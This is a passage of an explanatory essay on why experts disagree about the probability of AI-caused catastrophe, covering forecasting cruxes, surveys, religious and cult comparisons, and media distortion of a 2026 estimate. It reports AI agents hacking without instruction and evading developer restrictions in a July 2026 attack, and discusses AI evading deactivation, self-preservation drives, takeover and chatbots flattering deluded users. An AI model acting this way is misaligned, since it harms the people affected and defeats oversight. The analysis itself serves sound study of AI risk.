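That is one percentage point less than today. (The institute measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale and gets 1.2 points, or about 5% of the gap.) The reduction comes entirely from the case in which METR doesn't find these abilities and Yael becomes less worried. If METR did find them, Blake and Yael would be further apart than before.

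For each group, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like its own members would change their minds. The concerned group's median estimate would fall to 6% if well-known safety researchers halved theirs, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question would not change their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants simply meant to follow their friends. If a person's trusted colleagues all become less worried, she can reasonably infer that they have seen something persuasive. She will infer much less when people whose reasoning she considers poor change their minds.

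Participants also disagreed about what some events would mean. They estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070. The median was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics, and every sceptic's estimate was lower than every concerned participant's. Of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, and four thought it would make no difference. Some argued that an AI able to produce such growth would be powerful enough to be dangerous, while others argued that people must have learned to control it.

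These conditional estimates are shaky. When the concerned group had ten minutes to consider a question about AI killing large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events, its median estimate for existential catastrophe rose to 37% if the events happened. With an hour to think, that figure fell to 17%. The concerned participants also tended to say that particular new policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several later lowered them because policymakers had started paying attention. The best crux may therefore account for more or less than one percentage point, and the institute may have missed better ones.

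### Which cruxes have resolved

Most of the questions have deadlines in 2030, but one of the events they cover, a developer disabling a power-seeking AI, appears to have happened already. The institute's examples of power-seeking include hacking without being told to and getting around a developer's restrictions. OpenAI's agents did both when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI later deactivated the main model involved. To count, the system must also have cost at least $10 million to develop, which is very likely for a leading model.

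The concerned group had given this event a 30% chance and the sceptics 5%, so it favours the concerned group's short-run forecasts by 6 to 1. It does much less to settle the main question. The groups' median answers to that question, assuming this event happened, were 30% and 0.2%, and the odds still differ by a factor of about 200. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that one reason is that people who expect AI to be safe imagine a mild event that barely meets the definition, while people who expect danger imagine an AI fighting off governments. The July attack was more serious than the mildest cases that fit the question, so a sceptic who had pictured one of those has reason to raise their estimate above 0.2%.

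The METR question is still open. It requires a conclusion that AI can evade deactivation outside the laboratory, and in July people were able to cut the agents off. The question about safety researchers may be hard to settle, because it requires three of five named people to say that their estimates have halved, and one of the five, Neel Nanda, has sometimes declined to give one.

### Near agreement over a thousand years

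At a participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a much broader set of bad outcomes over a much longer period. These included extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population, and average life satisfaction falling below 4 out of 10.

| Median probability that AI causes at least one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
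| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to almost 40% because the median of a total need not equal the total of the medians.)

Many of the sceptics expect serious trouble from AI, but later. They do expect AI to become capable. Their median probability that AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 was 90%, compared with 88% for the concerned group. But they thought that the remaining tasks could be important, that robots would lag behind and that people might decide not to deploy such systems widely. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics answering "never".

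The groups agree partly because very different outcomes were put into one category. A sceptic who expects widespread misery from misuse of AI and a safety researcher who expects extinction can both answer 35%. The groups remained far apart on extinction itself. The median estimate of the chance that an AI would deliberately kill everyone by 2100 was 12% in the more worried group and 0.02% among the sceptics. Still, the estimates for the next thousand years show that the dispute isn't simply about whether AI is dangerous. Several sceptics said their own estimates were much too high for comfort.

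### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

The collaboration included only 22 people, and the institute had chosen them because they disagreed. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field looked for similar divisions in a wider group. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements about AI and their familiarity with several technical terms.

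Field found two clusters of belief. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that humans can always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to think that advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

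These are clusters of answers, and they don't divide the respondents neatly into two groups. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was above 0.25 in size, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. In the survey, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% must hold beliefs from both clusters. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% and keeps hearing that it is 50% could reasonably agree with both statements.

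Respondents who knew less about AI safety were also less concerned. Field's main example is "instrumental convergence", the hypothesis that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. According to the abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of it, but the results section gives 21% as the share who knew the term well or fairly well. The table groups together those who had never heard of it and those who had *only* heard of it, at 63%. So at least 37% had heard of it, and the true share is probably higher.

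Respondents who didn't know the term may still have known the idea. Just over half of the respondents agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control. Many were also unfamiliar with specialised terms from their own field. For example, 43% knew little or nothing about "empirical risk minimization", a basic concept in machine learning theory.

### Knowledge, concern and selection

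Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the research. He found a correlation of −0.23 between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. He calls the general link between familiarity and concern strong, but a correlation of this size accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Another comparison looks more striking but rests on a small group. Only about 25 people knew the term "scalable oversight", which refers to methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of these, 15%, or about four people, thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the other respondents.

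The same correlation would appear if concern came first. A researcher who starts to worry about AI will probably read about it and learn the vocabulary, while a colleague who thinks the worry is silly has little reason to. Field measured knowledge and concern at the same time, so his correlations can't show which came first.

Selection could also produce the correlation. People who fear AI are more likely to become safety researchers, and safety researchers have to learn these terms for their work. They made up only 9.3% of Field's sample, apparently about eight people, and most came from a single fellowship programme, which also funded the study. But if they scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, which is plausible, they alone would produce a correlation of between −0.15 and −0.2, even if knowledge and concern were unrelated among the other respondents.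 With so few of them, Field's averages for safety researchers are also weak evidence about the profession.

The best way to separate these explanations is to teach a randomly chosen group more about AI and see whether their concern rises. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. None had a statistically significant effect on opinions. But only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per reading, and people learn little about a subject from less than five minutes of reading.

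Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on the arguments and could explain them afterwards, yet their median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points. So a lack of knowledge can't fully explain scepticism. It may still explain some of the scepticism among machine learning researchers in general, because the institute recruited sceptics whose estimates had stayed below 1% throughout the tournament, which excluded anyone the arguments had already persuaded.

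Selection probably affects both sides. Superforecasters earn the title by answering short-run questions well, which may favour people who are slow to believe in upheaval. AI safety attracts people who find abstract arguments about the future convincing enough to build a career on. The institute also found that the sceptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, and suggested that personality might play a part. To measure how much of the disagreement comes from selection, researchers could record students' estimates before they choose a field and again several years later. If future safety researchers were already more worried at the start, the field's high estimates would be weaker evidence of what its members have learned.

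### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the dispute to assumptions that have little to do with AI. The sceptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly, that long chains of events rarely work out as predicted and that people respond to danger. The concerned group pointed out that many large mammals died out after humans arrived, and expected a more intelligent AI to put humans at a similar disadvantage. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old will soon die out, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans will go on living safely alongside something smarter than they are.

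The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. A commenter on the institute's summary asks whether the group reasons this way about everything or only about AI, which might be special pleading. Another replies that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to offer a theory of why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the record. That seems right, but needing a theory doesn't make it more reliable. As the first commenter answers, long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and this one's failure to persuade careful forecasters is a bad sign.

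*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains a proof by the mathematician Robert Aumann that perfectly rational people must have the same estimates if they start from identical probabilities, all know one another's current estimates, and know one another to be rational. The proof doesn't apply to the two groups, because they clearly started from different probabilities, so they could share all their evidence and still disagree.

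Suppose a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% and a safety researcher who puts it at 20% see the same incident and agree that its likelihood ratio is 8. The sceptic should move to about 1% and the safety researcher to 67%. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 20 to 66 percentage points, and their odds still differ by a factor of about 200. After four more independent incidents of the same strength, they would reach 97.5% and 99.99%. Shared evidence can eventually bring very different estimates close together, but it takes a lot, and for AI there has not been much. Two people who also disagree about what an incident means, as the participants did about rapid economic growth, may take even longer to converge.

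A persistent gap therefore doesn't prove that either side is dogmatic, or show that both starting points are reasonable, since a person can update perfectly from an unreasonable one. Most participants did name events that would change their minds and put numbers on them, which a dogmatist would be unlikely to do. The median sceptic said the estimate should rise tenfold, to 1%, if METR reports before the end of 2030 that AI can replicate and evade deactivation. Yael has committed to lowering hers to 19.4% if no such finding comes.

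## Whether belief in AI risk works as a doctrine

The participants in that study had agreed to say what would change their minds, so we can learn little from them about how other people hold the same views. Critics often call the wider AI safety movement a religion or a cult. They may mean that it predicts something like an apocalypse, that its members behave like a sect, or that no evidence could change what its members believe. Each can be true without the others, and only the last accuses them of holding a doctrine. An astronomer who warns of an approaching comet also predicts something like an apocalypse, and members of a close-knit sect may hold some of their beliefs for good reasons.

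### The resemblance to religious prophecy

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared AI predictions with religious ones in a 2008 article on what he called "Apocalyptic AI". He studied popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected intelligent machines to create a paradise in which people would leave their bodies and live on as software. Geraci argued that these promises closely follow Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, in which a corrupt world gives way to a perfect one and the faithful receive new, purified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil were optimists, so his comparison mostly concerned hopes of salvation rather than fears of extinction.

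In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) extends the comparison to people who expect disaster. In Thelot's account, apocalyptic stories have six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a moment when humanity may perish, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, people lose their jobs during the time of suffering, and the rescuers are the researchers who work out how to give a superintelligence human values. Thelot concludes that the resemblance makes the warnings less important for policy.

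Parts of the comparison fit well. Eliezer Yudkowsky still thinks a superintelligence with human values would be desirable, partly because it could help humanity settle other solar systems. But Thelot's sequence combines the optimists' promise of escape from the body with the pessimists' prediction of extinction. And apocalyptic religion offers its followers a place among the saved, whereas people who accept Yudkowsky's prediction expect to die with everyone else.

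The six stages also fit some real dangers. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second, and a warning about a real asteroid would follow much of the pattern. The resemblance therefore counts against a warning only if false warnings fit the pattern more often than true ones do. They probably do to some extent, because a familiar story spreads easily whether or not it is true. Familiarity may also distort a true warning. A gradual loss of control, spread over decades and many companies, is a less gripping story than a single rebellious machine, so the public may hear too much about the machine. Briggs makes a different argument by counting failed prophecies, which relies on past outcomes rather than resemblance.

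### The TESCREAL thesis

In 2023 the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru named the supposed religion TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four movements hope to transform humanity through technology, for example by ending ageing or copying minds into computers. Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, and longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres calls the bundle a secular religion that promises immortality and a paradise without suffering, and compares the arrival of superhuman AI in these visions to the Rapture.

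Torres and Gebru ask why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence at all. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces their paper with that question. They trace the motives partly to eugenics. In Torres's view, people who fear AI and people who want to speed it up hold closely related views despite their disagreements, since both hope that humanity's descendants will eventually colonise space.

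The TESCREAL thesis gives no reason to think that AI is safe or to dismiss the risk of extinction. Torres, who defends the thesis, predicts that any attempt to build the utopia it describes will end in human extinction, and that even the best outcome of the AI race would eliminate our species. Most AI safety researchers are less confident of disaster than Torres is.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the thesis is highly polemical and leaves out parts of AI's history that don't fit it. The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, doubts that the label explains anything. Brennan points out that the investor Marc Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or make everyone immortal. The label covers both Andreessen, whose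 p(doom) is 0%, and Yudkowsky, who is nearly certain of doom, so the thesis can't explain either estimate.

Ideas with ugly origins can be correct. Researchers in Nazi Germany published some of the earliest statistical evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and later studies elsewhere confirmed the link. Origins matter more when people have to take a claim on trust. A p(doom) usually rests on somebody's judgement, so it is reasonable to ask where that person learned to judge such risks and who would have corrected their mistakes.

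### Whether the community behaves like a sect

In *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture* (Canopy Forum, 2025), Isaac Barnes May, a scholar of law and religion, applies an American legal test for religion to effective altruism and rationalism. The test, which a federal judge proposed in 1979, asks whether a set of beliefs deals with ultimate questions, is comprehensive, and has outward signs such as rituals or clergy. Barnes May finds that both movements meet the first two criteria, mainly because many members believe that the universe is a computer simulation and that AI will bring either utopia or extinction. They fit the third least well because they have no trained clergy, though many effective altruists pledge a tenth of their income to charity, as some Christians do.

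Courts use this test to decide which groups the constitution's religion clauses cover, not whether a belief is true. Much of what satisfies the test is also irrelevant to AI risk. A person can reject the simulation theory, pledge nothing and still think that a superintelligence would be hard to control. Barnes May wants policymakers to know which expert witnesses belong to these communities, just as they know that a Catholic bioethicist is Catholic, but doesn't want them to ignore the communities.

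The most detailed study of the community's habits is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues. An epistemic culture is the way a group produces and checks its knowledge. The researchers examined web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that these activities both recruit people and produce knowledge, which makes moral convictions and factual claims hard to separate. In a typical case they describe, a student joins a university group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, takes a job at a technology company because of what she has read, and follows new research on the group's forums.

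Ahmed gave more detail in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink. The team began in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried. Members tended to come from the same few disciplines, including computer science, mathematics, philosophy and physics, and to read the same few books. They published research on forums without peer review and built on one another's work very quickly, because they thought the problem was urgent.

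Starting from one donor's grants is a good way to find connected people, but it can exaggerate how close-knit the whole field is. The team also chose not to examine other communities in depth, so the study can't show that AI safety is more insular than string theory or the rival field of AI ethics. Ahmed is openly sceptical of the movement, and its critics also have shared assumptions and favoured venues. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* shows that her study and the TESCREAL paper appeared in the same special issue of a journal, an issue critical of the AI industry's power.

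Transformer, a publication with ties to the movement, describes similar habits in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. The article reports that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. The same small circle of donors pays for much of the training of new researchers. Many researchers live with, date and work alongside one another in the San Francisco area. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site, a researcher must win the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough. When David Krueger, an AI professor, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual venues, one answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

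Such habits can weaken research without anyone being dishonest. *Epistemics Part 1*, on the blog Reflective Altruism, argues that a foundation's money can steer scholars towards some questions, and that where work is published affects how carefully anyone checks it. Transformer quotes researchers who compare studies of scheming AI with the ape-language research of fifty years ago, in which investigators hoping to find language read too much into the apes' behaviour.

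Insularity also makes agreement weaker evidence. Suppose ten researchers warn of catastrophe, and each warning is twice as probable if the danger is real as if it isn't. If they reached their views independently, their warnings have a combined likelihood ratio of about 1,000 (2 to the tenth power). If all ten took their view from the same book, the ratio is about 2. The same is true of ten investors who got the view that the danger is imaginary from one another.

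Leaders of a sect usually discourage doubt, however, whereas Open Philanthropy, the main funder here, has paid for it. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports 135 entries to a competition for arguments that might change Open Philanthropy's views on AI. Open Philanthropy also gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the 2022 tournament, which included superforecasters' low estimates. Ahmed and colleagues list prize competitions among the ways the community sustains itself, and a contest can do that while also attracting criticism. Judging how seriously a funder takes its critics would require checking whether its grants changed afterwards.

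Members also disagree openly. *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture* describes 17 interviews in which many experts named an AI takeover as the main threat, but the interviewer met more opposition to such standard views than expected. Brennan told Religion News Service of parties at which "half of the party thinks that the other half is driving humanity extinct", because some guests work at Anthropic. Sects tend to expel people over smaller disagreements. Published odds also let outsiders notice when a group is wrong, which vague prophecies don't, although giving a number can also signal membership.

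The cult accusation intensified in 2026, when prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder after someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The suspect had cited Yudkowsky's influence, and Andreessen blamed an "apocalypse cult". The man's parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. One alleged attacker is poor evidence about a movement, particularly since safety advocates overwhelmingly condemned the attack. Yudkowsky himself insisted that only law can prevent extinction.

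### Factual belief and religious credence

The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen offers a more precise way to ask whether people hold a belief as they would hold a religious one. In a 2014 paper, and later in his book *Religion as Make-Believe*, he distinguishes factual belief from what he calls religious credence. (His term has nothing to do with credences in the sense of probabilities.) A factual belief has three marks:

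- It guides behaviour in every setting. Children who pretend that mud is cake still believe it is mud, and don't eat it.
- It supports conclusions about other things. Someone who believes that a bridge has collapsed also expects the bus to be late.
- It gives way to contrary evidence, whether or not the person wants it to.

In Van Leeuwen's account, a religious credence guides behaviour mainly in special settings such as worship, and it can survive contrary evidence. It helps define who belongs to a group. Believers feel they ought to act on it, they elaborate on it freely, and they accept it from people with special authority.

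By the first two marks, the most committed pessimists hold factual beliefs. Some of Yudkowsky's readers took jobs at AI companies, hoping to make those companies' systems safer. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. Such a person's forecast changes their decision about publishing, as a factual belief should, but if they don't publish, outsiders can't check the forecast.

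The belief looks weaker among the AI researchers who put the risk at 10% or more in the December 2024 survey but did not choose slower progress. Some may have had good reasons not to. But for others, their estimate may have affected only their answer to the questionnaire, which would be closer to Van Leeuwen's religious credence than anything Yudkowsky's followers do.

If people concerned about AI risk deferred to an authority, their estimates should be close to that authority's. Yudkowsky has influenced the field more than almost anyone, yet Paul Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, and the median concerned participant in the adversarial collaboration ended at 20%, both well below Yudkowsky's own estimate. People may still defer to him on other matters, such as which arguments deserve attention.

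A belief can pass these tests and still be false. In 2011 some followers of the American preacher Harold Camping applied their belief well beyond church when they spent their savings to advertise that Judgement Day would come on 21 May. Such cases also support an objection from the philosopher Neil Levy, who argues that many believers treat religious claims as plain facts. The third test, the response to evidence, therefore matters most.

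By that measure, the community's record is mixed but better than the cult accusation implies. Joseph Carlsmith raised his estimate, while a LessWrong contributor and about half of the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration lowered theirs. The reductions are especially informative because they bring no social benefit in a group that rewards alarm. Some of those participants cited growing attention from governments and the public, which anyone could check. Robins, who belongs to neither extreme, revised his estimate mainly because he changed his method.

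### Near certainty on both sides

*The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview* cites two estimates of the odds of catastrophe: 99.5% from Yudkowsky and "above 95 percent" from Nate Soares, his co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares objects even to the word "risk". When a car is careening towards a cliff, he says, nobody discusses "gravity risk"; they shout to stop the car. The comparison works only for someone who already accepts the danger. Unlike gravity, that danger is disputed, because people doubt that superintelligence is close or that its makers would lose control of it, and "risk" is an ordinary word for a danger that may not materialise.

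A probability close to 0 or 100% hardly changes even when the person who holds it updates correctly. The table treats five stated probabilities as exact and shows what each should become after evidence for the opposite view.

| Whose estimate | Stated | After evidence of 2 to 1 against it | After 10 to 1 against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 99.5% | 99.0% | 95.2% |
| Soares | 95% | 90.5% | 65.5% |
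| Median concerned participant | 20% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Yann LeCun | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Andreessen | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Yudkowsky could repeat his 99.5% after a piece of good news without having ignored it. How he reached that figure matters more. Someone who began at 50% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to reach 99.5%, and about 10,000 in the other direction to reach LeCun's 0.01%. Either man may reply that 50% is the wrong place to begin, but his confidence then depends heavily on a starting assumption that no experiment has tested.

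Yudkowsky once held nearly the opposite view. In 2000 he wrote that superhuman AI would be good and that people should help bring it about. He changed his mind after concluding that nobody knew how to give such a system human values. His reversal on the central question of his career suggests that he can be persuaded by argument, though it happened long ago.

Evidence from existing systems should still affect his present position. He and Soares argue that companies grow AI systems without understanding them and so can't reliably prevent unwanted behaviour. Some chatbots kept flattering deluded users even after their makers tried to stop it, which fits that argument. If a company eliminated the flattery and could explain why its method worked, both men should become slightly less worried. They could fairly reply that fixing a chatbot proves little about a superintelligence, but by the same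 reasoning the chatbot's faults also prove little about one.

Their opponents also make claims that evidence can hardly refute. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes LeCun's statement that AI is "intrinsically good" because it makes people smarter, and Andreessen's that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will". No incident can refute a claim about what AI intrinsically is, and "never" dismisses all future evidence in advance. Andreessen, a venture capitalist, has also speculated that venture capital might be the only occupation left when AI does everything else, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that technology never destroys jobs.

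Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, has its own prophecy. Its supporters want rapid, unregulated AI development, and some say failing to accelerate is the real existential threat. An early e/acc website declared "no affinity for biological humans". Qureshi quotes the writer Jasmine Sun on someone with a similar outlook, who thought superintelligent AI would deserve the future more than people do. Sun doesn't think this view is common in AI companies. Someone who held it could expect humanity to disappear and still oppose every precaution, so evidence of danger would not change what they wanted.

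The most literally religious argument in the debate comes from an opponent of restrictions, the investor Peter Thiel. In lectures that ended in October 2025, Thiel, who had earlier funded Yudkowsky's institute, suggested that the Antichrist would be someone like Yudkowsky or the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg. If resemblance to religion were enough to discredit a policy, it would also discredit opposition to AI regulation.

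The article that quotes Soares describes two opposing worldviews, although its title is aimed only at pessimists. One holds that superintelligence will kill everyone, and the other that AI is a normal technology, comparable to electricity, to which society will adapt. Each combines assumptions, ways of reading evidence, predictions and values. The writer found it hard to entertain both at once, and compares them to the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. Someone with this difficulty isn't necessarily dogmatic, because they may be able to revise each prediction separately even if they rarely revise the assumptions that connect them.

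### Three doctrines that are sets of predictions

Amadori and colleagues use "doctrine" to mean a group of linked forecasts, based on a review of experts' public statements. Two questions separate most of the positions.

| Doctrine | Will superintelligence arrive soon? | Can its makers control it? | Main prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Probably | Yes | Whoever builds it first can overpower everyone else |
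| Extinction | Probably | No | Humanity dies out or permanently loses power |
| Replacement | No, or it changes less than people think | Mostly yes | AI takes over many tasks, but the economy and world order survive |

A person can divide her credence among these views, so they are not articles of faith. She might give 60% to replacement, 25% to dominance and 15% to extinction, and change the numbers as AI develops. Amadori and colleagues say that many experts hedge in this way. They cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on the lasting advantage a lead in AI could bring, on AI's ordinary economic benefits, and on the 10 to 25% chance he gives to something going catastrophically wrong. Their summary on LessWrong, *Three main views on the future of AI*, drops the word "doctrine" from its title and describes clusters of expert opinion.

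The predictions within a cluster support one another, which helps explain why people seem to change their minds all at once or not at all. If AI learned to do most AI research and progress then sped up sharply, someone in the replacement group would have to reconsider her predictions about military power, employment and extinction together. Faster progress alone would not be enough for her to decide whether to expect dominance or extinction. She would also have to judge whether people could control the resulting AI.

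The classification comes from people with a stake in the dispute. The published version of *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* lists Amadori and Andrea Miotti at ControlAI, a London group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and Eva Behrens and Gabriel Alfour at Conjecture, a London AI company. They conclude by calling for urgent international coordination, without waiting for agreement that superintelligence is near. They describe the extinction doctrine in detail, but their replacement doctrine is a broad category that includes both people who expect mass unemployment and people who expect hardly any. A sceptic might have split that category in two and merged the others. Readers can still check the quotations, however, and the two questions are useful regardless of who chose them.

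### Arguments from motive

Some critics say that companies talk about extinction because it sells AI. Transformer calls this "safety-washing," in which executives warn that powerful AI could be catastrophic, then present themselves as the responsible people who must build it first. A warning also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Ahmed regards the public release of ChatGPT, which did much to spread fears about AI, as a marketing stunt.

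Testimony is weaker evidence when the speaker has something to gain from it. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not it believed it, the likelihood ratio is 1 and listeners should ignore the warning. The warning would be evidence against the danger only if the company warned less often when the danger was real. The company's motive also does not weaken an argument or experiment that outsiders can check without trusting the company.

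Commercial interest explains some warnings much better than others. Yudkowsky founded his institute about 25 years ago, long before companies sold chatbots, and he now wants AI companies to stop. Charities and researchers can also profit from alarm, as Tim Tyler suggested when he coined "p(doom)", but many could earn far more by building AI.

The companies also have reasons to play down risks. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through research papers for unflattering implications, and another former researcher said that claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. A vague warning about future superintelligence can make a company look important, but a specific fault in its current product only embarrasses it. A company's admission that its own safeguards failed therefore deserves more weight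 than its chief executive's p(doom).

People who dismiss the risk have motives as well. Andreessen invests in technology companies that regulation could make less profitable. Amadori and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that many people who describe a race between the United States and China stand to gain from the investment and light regulation that such talk encourages. Torres, who once wrote alongside leading transhumanists and now calls themself an "ardent apostate", knows the movement from inside but may judge it more harshly for having left. The movement's largest funder also funds Transformer, which gave Transformer a reason to be gentle, so its criticism of the movement is more credible than the same criticism would be from a rival.

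## How estimates change as they are repeated

Readers can weigh a speaker's motives only if they know what the speaker claimed. Many outlets slightly changed the claim when they reported the best-known p(doom) of 2026.

### From "the next decade" to "by 2030"

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training language models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He was describing other people's beliefs and gave no probability.

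Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed the two posts together, though Coxon's claim covered the period to about 2030 and Hubinger's the period to September 2036. Only Hubinger gave a number. He could agree with Coxon without putting the risk by 2030 anywhere near 10%, because the "could" in Coxon's sentence fits almost any probability above zero.

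CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quoted Hubinger in full, and Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* added that this was his personal view and not an official Anthropic estimate. Other outlets combined the two posts. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gave the right deadline in its text, but the summary above it credited Anthropic "researchers" with an estimate of more than 10% "this decade". The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attached Coxon's name and deadline to Hubinger's number, though the summary below it reported both men's statements correctly. Shendruk (2026), who criticized the number in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger exactly but a few lines later restated his estimate as a chance of destruction by 2030.

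The mistake presumably happened because "the end of the decade" and "the next decade" sound alike, but it changes the estimate a lot. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% risk over ten years would mean about 4.4% by the end of 2030, while a 10% risk by the end of 2030 would mean about 22% over the ten years.

Some versions instead changed whose estimate it was or what condition it carried. A reporter on the public television station TPT paraphrased Hubinger as saying "We think there's a more than 10 percent chance". Hubinger had used "we" for the belief that AI could kill everyone but "I personally" for the number, and nobody has published how many of his colleagues share it. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) dropped the "more than" and added that the risk applies "without proper safeguards". If Hubinger thought there was an even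 chance of safeguards good enough to remove the danger, his overall 10% would imply a 20% risk without them. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) weakened the claim to a "non-zero chance", which hardly anyone disputes.

The Canadian newspaper L'Express attributed a 10% chance within ten years to Coxon. He did give that figure three days after his resignation, according to TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026), so this may not be the same confusion. His estimate assumed that AI companies don't get the problem under control, a condition L'Express left out. It is unclear whether he had reached the number himself or adopted Hubinger's.

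### Where the number came from

Articles differed widely in how they explained the basis for the 10%, sometimes within the same outlet. Axios appears three times in the table because it also published an analysis that day, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

| Outlet | Account of where such figures come from |
|---|---|
| CBS News | None |
| Los Angeles Times | None |
| Financial Express | Hubinger's personal view |
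| TMZ | Coxon's "calculations" |
| Axios, news report | The warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise" |
| Axios, analysis | Researchers "routinely debate and calculate" the risk; 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty |
| Scribner, for Axios | There is "no scientific way to determine the odds" |
| Shendruk | "a hunch with a percent sign" |

"Calculate" is the most misleading word here, since it suggests that somebody put data into a formula, and Hubinger's post contains no derivation. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that most non-technical people, including journalists, will still take the figure as an expert estimate because of Hubinger's job title. Geoffrey Hinton has been more open about the guesswork behind such estimates than most of the people who quote him. Harford reports that Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable"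 but that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Hinton also told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is making a wild guess.

The Spanish technology site Xataka went further in *Están jugando con nuestras vidas*, calling the 10% meaningless and saying that it could just as well be 90% or 0%. A lack of measurements widens the range of reasonable estimates, but it doesn't make 0% as reasonable as 10%, because 0% would require showing that the catastrophe is impossible. Xataka more reasonably treats Coxon's decision to give up his financial stake in Anthropic as evidence that he believes his warning, but not that the warning is correct.

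Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, but according to Fortune (2026), more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023. Gizmodo noted that Coxon acknowledged he was revealing no secrets about what industry leaders believe. The post gave people who already knew those leaders' views almost no reason to change their estimates of the risk. It was more informative for people who thought the warnings were marketing, because Coxon reported that executives sound more frightened in private than in the press.

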